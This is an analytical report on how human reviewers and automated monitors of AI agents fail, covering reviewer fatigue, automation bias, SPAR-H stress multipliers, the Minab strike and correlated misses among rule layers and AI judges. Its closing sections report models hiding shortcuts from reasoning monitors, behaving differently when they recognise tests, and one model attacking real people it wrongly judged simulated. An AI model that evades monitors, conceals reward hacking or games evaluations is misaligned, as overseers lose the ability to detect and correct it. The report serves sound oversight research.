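Many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) work behind a guard, a filter that allows safe-looking actions and escalates the rest to a human. Escalating more actions may prevent more harm, but it adds to the reviewer's workload. Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, judging that 83 needed approval or blocking, and used fixed rules and a language model to score the risk of each action.

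The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If fatigue begins after 25 reviews, for example, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

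| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the escalation rate increases, safety therefore rises at first, because the guard lets fewer dangerous actions run without review, and then falls as the reviewer tires.

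No human reviewers took part, and Turan says the inverted U follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break, and the high percentages partly reflect a set of actions that Turan chose to be difficult. An organisation therefore can't use the table to decide how much to escalate. But the table does show why a test outside a crisis could mislead. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no fatigue errors at 20 cases per shift, so testing at that load wouldn't reveal what happens at 65.

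For borderline cases, a miss rate depends partly on who decides what counts as an error. In Turan's simulation, a language model labelled the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Human reviewers may agree more or less than that.

### Time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested whether time pressure makes it worse. They asked 28 people with pathology training to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with an AI system's estimates in view. In each round, half the images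 came with a ten-second countdown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (about 7%), a participant who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Many of the 560 were cases in which this could not happen, because the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases in which the participant was right and the AI was wrong, and that rate is much closer to a miss rate for human review.

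Such errors were as common with the countdown as without it, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. But these are small numbers. Even if all the estimates were independent, the data would be compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction, so time pressure could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it.

The errors averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test this difference formally, and the errors varied so much that it could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, a record of how often reviewers fail would not show it. An analyst would have to assume more damage per missed error in a crisis, even if the miss rate stayed constant.

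The evidence for greater reliance on the AI is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate did, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Their paper uses data from the same 28 people, so it isn't a replication. Some earlier experiments found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, and others found that it reduced it.

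Relying on AI advice is harmful only when the advice is wrong. In the pathology experiment, AI advice made participants more accurate overall and seemed to reduce the effect of the countdown. Under time pressure, average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI advice, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. An AI system may therefore help hurried staff in a crisis if it stays accurate, but is more likely to mislead them if it becomes less accurate.

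An AI system's good record could also make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This would create wrong-way risk if an AI system worked well for months and then failed in unusual conditions. However, *Bias in the Loop*, a large experiment on checking AI output, found no meaningful effect from making the AI's first few suggestions all correct or all wrong.

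### Checking the work of AI agents

Pathologists in the experiment checked a single number, but someone overseeing an AI agent may have to check a long series of actions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

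If reviewers feel equally confident when they miss most defects and when they find them, asking them after an emergency whether they coped is a poor way to estimate their miss rate under stress. They also may not ask for help when a case is beyond them.

Faster review is not necessarily more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. In a crisis, such a display might still reduce the number of late cases by shortening the queue, without improving the checks.

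None of these experiments compares calm conditions with an emergency. They suggest that the normal miss rate for subtle errors may already be high, which limits how much an emergency can raise it. If reviewers miss 50% of such errors in calm conditions, the rate in an emergency can be at most twice as high.

### Stress and the SPAR-H multipliers

The nuclear industry has tried for decades to quantify human error in emergencies. Its field of human reliability analysis estimates the probability that operators will fail at a given task. A widely used method, SPAR-H, starts with a base probability of failure and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that helps or hinders the operators. The base is 1% for diagnosis, which includes noticing and deciding, and 0.1% for carrying out an action. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman,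 2007) lists the multipliers and traces their sources. Those for diagnosis include the following.

| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| Barely adequate time | 10 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Highly complex situation | 5 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 |
| Highly experienced staff | 0.5 |

If time is inadequate, SPAR-H sets the probability of failure to 100% instead of using a multiplier.

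Suppose an operator has barely enough time to diagnose a fault and is under extreme stress. The estimated chance of failure is 1% × 10 × 5, or 50%. With extra time and no unusual stress, it would be 0.1%, so the time pressure and stress make failure 500 times as likely.

Adding a highly complex situation would give 250%, an impossible probability. One remedy is to multiply the odds (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success) instead. SPAR-H makes an equivalent correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable, which here gives about 72%. An analyst who borrows these multipliers for AI oversight needs the correction at much smaller multipliers, because miss rates usually start well above 1%. A normal miss rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Doubling those odds for high stress gives a miss rate of about 10%, and multiplying them by 50 for extreme stress and scarce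 time gives 72%.

The multipliers are less well supported than they look. Boring and Blackman explain that many come from an older handbook, THERP, and that SPAR-H's developers used expert judgement to fill the gaps. The time multipliers come from estimates for control-room crews with 20, 30 or 60 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event, not for someone with six minutes, or ten seconds, to check an AI system's output. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error probability of 25% and SPAR-H gives 5%. THERP notes that there is little data on extreme stress, partly because experiments on it are difficult and ethically problematic.

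Multiplication also assumes that each condition has the same effect whatever the others are. Scarce time probably causes stress, so multiplying by a factor for each may count part of the effect twice. Together, they could also have a larger effect than the product of their separate effects. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not combine as the method assumes and that the method does not guarantee valid estimates.

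### What happened when real crews faced complicated accidents

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) compares such estimates with the behaviour of real reactor crews in simulators. Fourteen crews in an international study faced two versions of the same accidents. The simple versions resembled routine training, and the complicated ones added faults such as failed instruments.

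In one accident, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crews had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it in time. One of 14 crews failed in the simple version and seven of 14 in the complicated one. In another accident, the reactor lost its normal water supply, and crews had to start emergency cooling before the steam generators dried out. Of the ten crews researchers could analyse, none failed in the simple version and seven failed in the complicated one.

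These differences are large but come from small samples. Seven failures in 14 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate from about 23% to 77%, and one failure in 14 is compatible with a rate of up to 34%. The success criteria were also stricter than in many real risk assessments, and crews that missed a deadline often completed the task later.

Misleading information had a particularly clear effect. In the complicated tube accident, a pressure valve stuck partly open, and crews had five minutes to order the closure of a backup valve. All seven crews whose display correctly showed the pressure valve as open gave the order in time, while none of the seven whose display wrongly showed it as closed did so. In the complicated water-supply accident, two of three water gauges stuck just above the level at which the procedure required crews to act, so a crew that followed the gauges literally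 would never have started emergency cooling.

The same could happen in AI oversight if an incident corrupts the data that reviewers use to check the system. More reviewers or calmer ones wouldn't help much if they all saw the same wrong reading. The simulator results therefore show that trained people can do badly when an emergency both puts them under stress and hides the evidence they need, and they don't isolate the effect of stress.

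Teams of analysts had predicted the crews' failure rates with various methods, including SPAR-H. They generally recognised which tasks were hardest, but many underestimated how often crews would fail at them. For the tube accident, estimates for the same task commonly differed by a factor of 30 to 100, even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest. In a smaller American study, teams using SPAR-H disagreed with one another somewhat more than teams using several other methods. That study had only two or three teams per method, too few to establish which method is most accurate.

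In a safety case, a SPAR-H estimate is more useful as a reason to test a condition than as evidence that the risk is low. If the multipliers give an estimated miss rate of 70% under stress, the organisation has a strong reason to run an exercise, but an estimate of 5% would be a weak reason to skip it.

### Stakes

People may try harder when mistakes have serious consequences, but extra effort improves review only if it helps them find errors. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had taken from tables in companies' emissions reports. Offering some of them a bonus for high accuracy had no meaningful effect on performance.

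A bonus for checking tables is a poor proxy for responsibility for someone's life, so the result does not rule out a benefit from much higher stakes, professional duty or the prospect of having to explain a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But an organisation needs its own evidence before it assumes that reviewers will be more accurate in emergencies because they will care more.

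The work required to reject the AI's answer did matter. When participants had to type in the correct value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. An emergency could have the same effect if blocking an action means writing a justification or finding a manager while the queue grows. Letting reviewers stop an action first and explain later could make blocking easier.

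How well reviewers correct an error can also depend on its direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong scores, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised mark was 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human one. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. If a crisis makes an AI system err mostly in one direction, such as denying too many requests for help, a miss rate that combines both directions could be wrong for that crisis.

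### USS Vincennes and Minab

Military cases involve the highest stakes, but outsiders usually know too little about them to estimate a miss rate. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

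On that account, the crew's error was the opposite of automation bias. The simple formula for expected harm leaves out such errors because it assumes that human review can only reduce the damage the AI system would do alone. Reviewers under stress may also add harm by overruling correct outputs, so an analyst should count wrong interventions as well as missed errors. One cannot tell from a single disaster how often stressed crews overrule correct information, and historians of such cases hear less about the times when a crew rightly distrusted a machine.

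The role of human review in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is still in dispute. The strike killed more than 100 children on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets in the campaign, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven combines satellite images, intelligence and other data, and can suggest targets. Its use in the campaign doesn't show what part it played in this strike.

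*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that human analysts had worked from outdated information. They said the compound containing the school had probably been on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. Under normal practice, people would have checked the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so.

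Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* gives a different account, in which Maven took the wrong classification from a database and passed it into the targeting process without verification. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* considers human error the key factor and notes that the military may not have used Maven's AI model, Anthropic's Claude, in this strike.

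Amnesty International USA quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude." But a human's final approval is little evidence of how good the check was. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, five months after the strike the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

Although they disagree about Maven, Albergotti and heise both report that the information was out of date. If so, analysts, software and final reviewers may all have relied on the same wrong record, and an extra approval would have added little protection unless the reviewer looked at newer images. The pace of the campaign may have made the checks less thorough, but nobody has published how many targets each reviewer handled or how long the reviews took. The case is a good reason to test reviewers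 with outdated data, but it does not show how much load or time pressure raises the miss rate.

### When review gets better in an emergency

Some emergency preparations could reduce the miss rate below its normal level. The simplest is to bring in more reviewers. The reviewer who receives 8 cases an hour clears 14% of them late. If arrivals double to 16 an hour and a second, equally fast reviewer joins the same queue, only about 2% of cases are late. Each reviewer is as busy as before, but neither sits idle while cases wait for the other. If each had a separate queue, 14% would still be late. A surge can therefore produce right-way risk for lateness if staffing keeps up with arrivals and reviewers share a queue.

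This result depends on the second reviewer being available and competent. An emergency that affects a whole region may keep staff away or give them other work, and newcomers may be slower. Calling for help also takes time. If 16 cases an hour arrive for two hours before the second reviewer starts, the queue will already be about 12 cases longer than usual.

Escalating difficult cases to senior staff could also help. In the pathology experiment, people with more professional experience and those more confident in their unaided judgement relied less on the AI's advice. But the researchers did not assign experience at random, and relying less on the advice helps only when it is wrong. SPAR-H gives highly experienced staff a multiplier of 0.5 for diagnosis, which would offset high stress but not extreme stress or scarce time. The benefit could also shrink if senior staff are out of practice because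 they usually leave the task to the AI.

Training may also affect automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a hypothetical target-identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. The cadets had received military training and some education about AI, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The study was also a survey in which nobody was in danger.

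Reviewers' attitudes may matter as much as their formal skill. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. If a public failure makes reviewers more suspicious, they may catch more errors, but they may also reject more correct outputs, as the Vincennes crew did. An organisation should therefore measure both how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

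The reactor crews provide some evidence that people can recover from an initial failure. In the complicated water-supply accident, all seven crews that failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators dried out started it within the next 25 minutes. Many analysts underestimated the chance of the first failure, then overestimated the chance of a second because they assumed that failing the first task would make a crew more likely to fail the next. A reviewer who misses an error at first may likewise catch it when its effects become visible. This second chance protects people only if the damage is still reversible, and an analyst should not count it again as a separate oversight layer.

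### What an organisation could estimate

The effect of load is the easiest to estimate, because an organisation's logs should contain arrival times, review times and the number of people on duty. The organisation can use these to simulate its review queue at two, five or ten times the normal volume. The simulation should use the variation in the logged review times, since some cases take much longer than an exponential distribution would suggest. The main uncertainty is how many cases a future crisis would bring.

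Logs don't record the errors that reviewers missed. Rested reviewers can look for them by rechecking a random sample of approvals from the busiest and quietest hours. But if 1% of approved cases contain an error, a sample of 500 would include about five such cases, too few for a useful comparison. A test with planted errors gives more information per case. It should combine the expected workload with realistic deadlines, because multiplying separate estimates for load and time pressure would require an assumption about how they interact. Some of the planted errors should come with outdated or wrong supporting data.

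Suppose reviewers miss 20 of 40 planted errors in such an exercise. The estimated stressed miss rate is then 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. The dependence multiplier would be between about 3.7 and 6.4 in the example from section 1, where the normal miss rate is 5% and the harm at stake rises hundredfold in a crisis. That would already be enough to reject the assumption that the crisis does not affect human review.

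The interval is too narrow if the same few people reviewed all the errors. One careless reviewer could account for many of the misses, so 40 errors spread over 20 reviewers are more informative than 40 errors split between two. The interval also covers only chance variation within the exercise, not differences between the exercise and a real emergency. People who know it's an exercise may be less frightened and more alert for planted errors, but they could also be less careful because their mistakes have no real consequences.

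No study provides a reliable correction for these differences. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on human oversight consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that there is a gap between research and practice. An analyst could multiply the odds of a miss by 5, the SPAR-H multiplier for stress, as a rough upper adjustment, and halve the odds as a lower one, since reviewers may be more careful in a real emergency. Applying these adjustments to the two ends of the confidence interval gives a miss rate under stress of about 20% to 90%, and a dependence multiplier of 2.5 to 8. Because the adjustments are judgements, these ranges have no stated confidence level. If the safety case fails at a 90% miss rate, the organisation needs either better evidence or a safeguard that doesn't depend on its reviewers.

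## Measuring whether automated monitors miss the same cases

Automated monitors don't tire, and an organisation can test one on thousands of cases in an afternoon, so they are an attractive safeguard where human reviewers may be overwhelmed. A second monitor usually costs little to add, but its value depends on whether it catches the cases that the first one misses. Software engineers studied this problem long before anyone used AI models as monitors, and found that separately built checks tend to fail on the same cases.

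### Why independently built checks fail together

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that versions of the same program written by separate teams would still fail together, even if the teams never spoke to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Engineers had hoped that writing several versions this way would make software more reliable, since one version's mistake would rarely coincide with another's.

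The same reasoning applies to monitors. Let θ be the chance that a monitor built by a certain method misses a particular case. If two teams independently build monitors by that method, the chance that both miss the case is θ². Averaging over all cases gives the joint miss rate:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the squared average. The other term, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, the two monitors miss more cases together than multiplication predicts.

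Suppose two monitors each miss 4% of easy cases and 64% of hard ones, and 10% of cases are hard. Each monitor misses 10% of cases overall, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The variance in miss rate across cases adds 3.24 percentage points, which makes the true joint rate 4.24%. About 97% of the cases that both monitors miss are hard.

Littlewood and Miller extended the result in 1989 to checks built by different methods, which may find different cases hard. If a and b are the two monitors' chances of missing a given case, the joint miss rate is

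E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b)

This is the identity from section 1, with a second monitor's miss rate in place of the harm at stake. The covariance can be negative. Suppose the second monitor misses only 1% of the cases that the first finds hard, and 11% of the rest. It still misses 10% overall, but the two together now miss 0.46%, less than half the rate they would miss if their errors were independent. A team can therefore do better than independence by deliberately choosing a different method.

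Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986, using 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Two research teams repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in 2026 and also found substantial overlap in failures.

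### One set of rules and four AI judges

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database or publish a password with one command, so many organisations check each proposed action before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, published in October 2026, Chenglin Yang ran five such checks on the same 1,119 labelled actions and counted misses among the 560 labelled dangerous enough to block.

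One check was a layer of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict. Three judges came from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 3.5% to 7.4% |
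| Rule layer and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 0.5% to 2.6% |

Adding a second judge halved the number of dangerous actions that got through, well short of the tenfold cut expected from multiplying the two judges' miss rates. Adding the rule layer cut the number more than eightfold, although the rules were less accurate than the second judge.

Yang summarises such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. If J is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), the number is

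n = ln J / ln g

Two layers that each miss 10% of cases count as 2 independent layers if 1% of cases get past both, as 1 if 10% do, and as 1.3 if 5% do. Reliability engineers more often describe this dependence with the beta factor, covered in the next section, but the beta factor doesn't show how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

The count can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. Suppose one layer misses 5% of cases and the other misses 50%, including all of that 5%. The weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, but the formula still gives 1.6. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible count for each stack, which assumes that every other layer also misses all the cases the best layer misses.

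When an escalation to a human is counted as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth only about 1.65. The rule layer with one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. The lowest possible value for each of these pairs was below 1.2, so unequal miss rates explain little of the difference.

A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how many dangerous actions it would catch that the other layers missed. Yang gave the rule layer extra patterns for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The extra patterns caught no dangerous action that any group of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught nearly everything the patterns were good at finding. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

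These results support choosing layers that work in different ways, but they don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang planned a formal test of independence before collecting the final judge data, and no pairing of the rules with a judge passed it. With only 7 to 14 joint misses in most pairings, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. Yang also developed the rule layer. Most of the test actions came from the same project, and the rules were patched after some of those actions exposed gaps, so the rules' miss rate is probably lower on those actions than it would be on new ones.

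### When a monitor passes the case to a human

Each layer could allow an action, block it, or return "review", which sends it to a human. OpenAI's judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges did so for between two and 17 and the rules for three. OpenAI's judge was easily the most accurate if a review counts as a catch, missing 1.4% of dangerous actions, but its accuracy was ordinary if a review counts as a miss, which raises its miss rate to 9.8%.

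Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches, and each time counting them favoured the judge that referred more. For example, that judge appeared to catch 21 dangerous actions that the other three judges had let through, but eight of those were only referrals. Excluding referrals also halved the apparent advantage of combining judges from different companies.

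Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't settle which count is right. The answer depends on the reviewer's own miss rate, and section 3 gave reasons to expect that rate to rise in an emergency. If referred actions are no harder for the reviewer than other actions, the miss rate of this judge and its reviewer is

1.4% + 8.4% × the reviewer's miss rate

The share of dangerous actions that get through is 1.8% with a reviewer who misses 5% and 5.6% with one who misses 50%, even though the judge returns the same verdicts. A monitor that often defers to people is therefore exposed to their wrong-way risk, and a test that counts every referral as a catch cannot detect it.

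### Hard cases or shared weaknesses

Two language-model judges might miss the same dangerous action because it would be hard for any check to recognise, or because language models share a particular weakness. A different kind of check could correct a weakness that only language models have. But if the action text contains too little information to reveal the danger, the organisation has to give its monitors more.

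Yang tried to separate the explanations by scoring each action's difficulty. For each pair of judges, the score was the share of the remaining layers that missed it. Yang then compared actions of similar difficulty to see how much of the excess in joint misses disappeared.

Difficulty, as measured by the other two judges, accounted for 54% or 62% of the excess, depending on how referrals were counted. Adding the rule layer to the measure reduced these figures to 32% and 48%. The actions and the judges' verdicts were the same throughout, so the range comes from the choice of measure. The rules' misses are weak evidence of what language models find hard, so including them dilutes the difficulty score.

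A difficulty score based on other language models cannot distinguish difficulty from a weakness they all have. If every judge misses a certain kind of command, that command will look hard. The overlap in misses that remains after adjusting for difficulty is not a reliable measure of shared weakness either, since it may come from difficulty that the score failed to detect. Yang concludes that the data cannot identify how much of the overlap comes from difficulty and how much from shared weakness.

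An organisation can use the joint miss rate without knowing its cause, as long as future cases resemble the tested ones. The cause matters more when predicting the rate in an unfamiliar situation. If the monitors miss the same cases because those cases are hard for all of them, anything that makes cases harder will probably weaken all the monitors at once.

### Monitors from different companies

Measurements so far give little evidence that adding a second monitor from a different company reduces shared weaknesses. Yang tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. The OpenAI and DeepSeek judges together were worth only 1.26 layers (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45), similar to a pair of Anthropic judges.

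Studies of language models in other tasks suggest the same thing. Goel and colleagues argued in 2025 that similar mistakes undermine the use of AI models to oversee one another. They developed a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement, because raw agreement is misleading for accurate models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make a mistake on the same question. Ghanem reports that they found models' errors becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, better models will lower each monitor's miss rate but also reduce the benefit of adding another monitor.

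Kim and colleagues, also in 2025, found that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't translate directly into a joint miss rate, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. Two monitors that both allow a dangerous action also agree automatically, whereas two models can give different wrong answers to a question with several possible answers.

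Ghanem attributes the similarity to what the models share. Models from competing companies may have learned from much of the same public text and code, or one may have learned from another's outputs. Verification standards usually require the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organisations could meet that requirement while renting the same AI model.

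A monitor may also share blind spots with the system it checks. Ghanem proposes comparing the monitor's miss rate on the system's own errors with its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. In an invented example, a monitor misses 8% of errors that people planted but 24% of those the system made itself, a ratio of 3. An organisation that tested the monitor only on planted errors would underestimate its miss rate on the system's own errors threefold. Organisations can use this ratio to check for specific wrong-way risk when a monitor runs on the same model as the system it oversees. Ghanem hypothesises that AI systems which build, defend and test software share blind spots, but nobody has yet measured all three roles together.

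### From hard cases to high stakes

Monitors that miss the same hard cases create wrong-way risk only if they also miss more when more is at stake. Yang's labels separate actions to allow from actions to warn about or block, but they don't record how much damage a blocked action would have done, so the data cannot show whether this happens.

The damage that gets through can depend heavily on which actions the judges miss. Suppose that 56 of the 560 dangerous actions would each do 100 units of damage and the other 504 would each do one unit. Two judges jointly miss 29 actions, so their joint miss rate is 5.2% whichever actions those are. The share of potential damage that gets through is 0.5% if all 29 are minor, 5.2% if the misses are spread proportionally across both groups, and 48% if all 29 are severe.

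It is hard to guess which is closest to the truth. Some of the most damaging actions, such as deleting a production database, are blatant and may be easy to catch. Others may look routine because the damage depends on facts that the command doesn't show, such as whether a backup exists or a hospital is using the system.

Monitors may plausibly miss more during a crisis because it may produce actions and data that their developers never considered. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two sets that the project had used to build or improve it. It missed 53% in a third set, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas that its rules did not address. The actions in the third set were not from a crisis, and nobody had designed them to defeat the rules.

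The AI judges caught most of the dangerous actions that the rules missed in that set. Together, the rules and one judge missed one to three of 87 dangerous actions, depending on the judge, if referrals counted as catches, and one to seven if they didn't. An unfamiliar situation can therefore make one kind of monitor fail while another still works, which is a good reason to combine different kinds.

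This protection may not last when a case is hard for every layer. Yang also ran the rules and Anthropic's judges on 558 risky commands that another research team had collected. If referrals count as misses, the rules missed 77% and the judges between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 means full dependence and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main set. The rates may be partly an artefact, because Yang treated every command as one to block and counted a mere warning as a miss. Still, layers that had seemed independent on the main set were no longer independent when most cases were hard.

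The Eckhardt-Lee formula shows what that could mean in a crisis. In the earlier example, 10% of cases were hard, each monitor missed 10% of all cases, and both missed the same 4.24%. If half of the cases in a crisis are hard and the monitors themselves don't change, each misses 34% and both miss the same 21% or so. Each monitor's miss rate is then 3.4 times as high as before, and the joint miss rate is nearly five times as high.

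This gives a mechanism, and some evidence that monitors miss more in unfamiliar and difficult cases. It doesn't establish that emergencies contain more of these cases, or that the most damaging errors are among them. An organisation has to measure both for its own system.

### When the AI system's behaviour changes

The rule layer and judges in Yang's study all checked a fixed set of actions, but real AI systems may change what a monitor can see. Many monitors read an AI system's written reasoning as well as its actions, because a system that intends to cheat on a task often writes that it will. If it stops writing this, every monitor that relies on the reasoning loses the same evidence.

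Google found an example of this in a training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

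A monitor that relied only on the model mentioning its shortcuts would therefore have missed about three times as large a share of them at the end as at the beginning. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number that the model didn't mention rose about fourfold. A team that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

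This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run that Google examined, the penalty could not affect the reasoning and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely cause. The figures don't show whether the unmentioned shortcuts were more harmful than the others, so they are evidence of common-cause failure among monitors but not of wrong-way risk.

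*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI had already warned that developers do not routinely track many of these properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. A miss rate measured on last year's model may therefore understate the rate for this year's, even with the same monitor.

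### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also give a misleading miss rate if the AI system behaves differently when tested. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that leading models can increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's later tests, says that models also sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

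In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

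Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, gives some evidence of how often suspicion of a test affects a model's choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts an AI judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

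The miss rate is a proportion, so a system that makes fewer errors during a test biases it only if the mix of errors also changes. Suppose that a system makes 20 obvious and 20 subtle errors in every 1,000 ordinary tasks, and that its monitor misses 5% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. The monitor misses ten of the 40 errors, or 25%. If the system still makes 20 obvious errors but only two subtle ones when it suspects a test, the monitor misses about two of the 22, or about 9%. The test then understates the number of missed errors by a factor of about five.

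The bias could also go the other way, since a model that suspects a test may suppress obvious errors and leave subtle ones. The suspicion also doesn't always improve behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model attempted an attack on real people who had no part in an AISI test. In replications, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that such people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe nothing is real.

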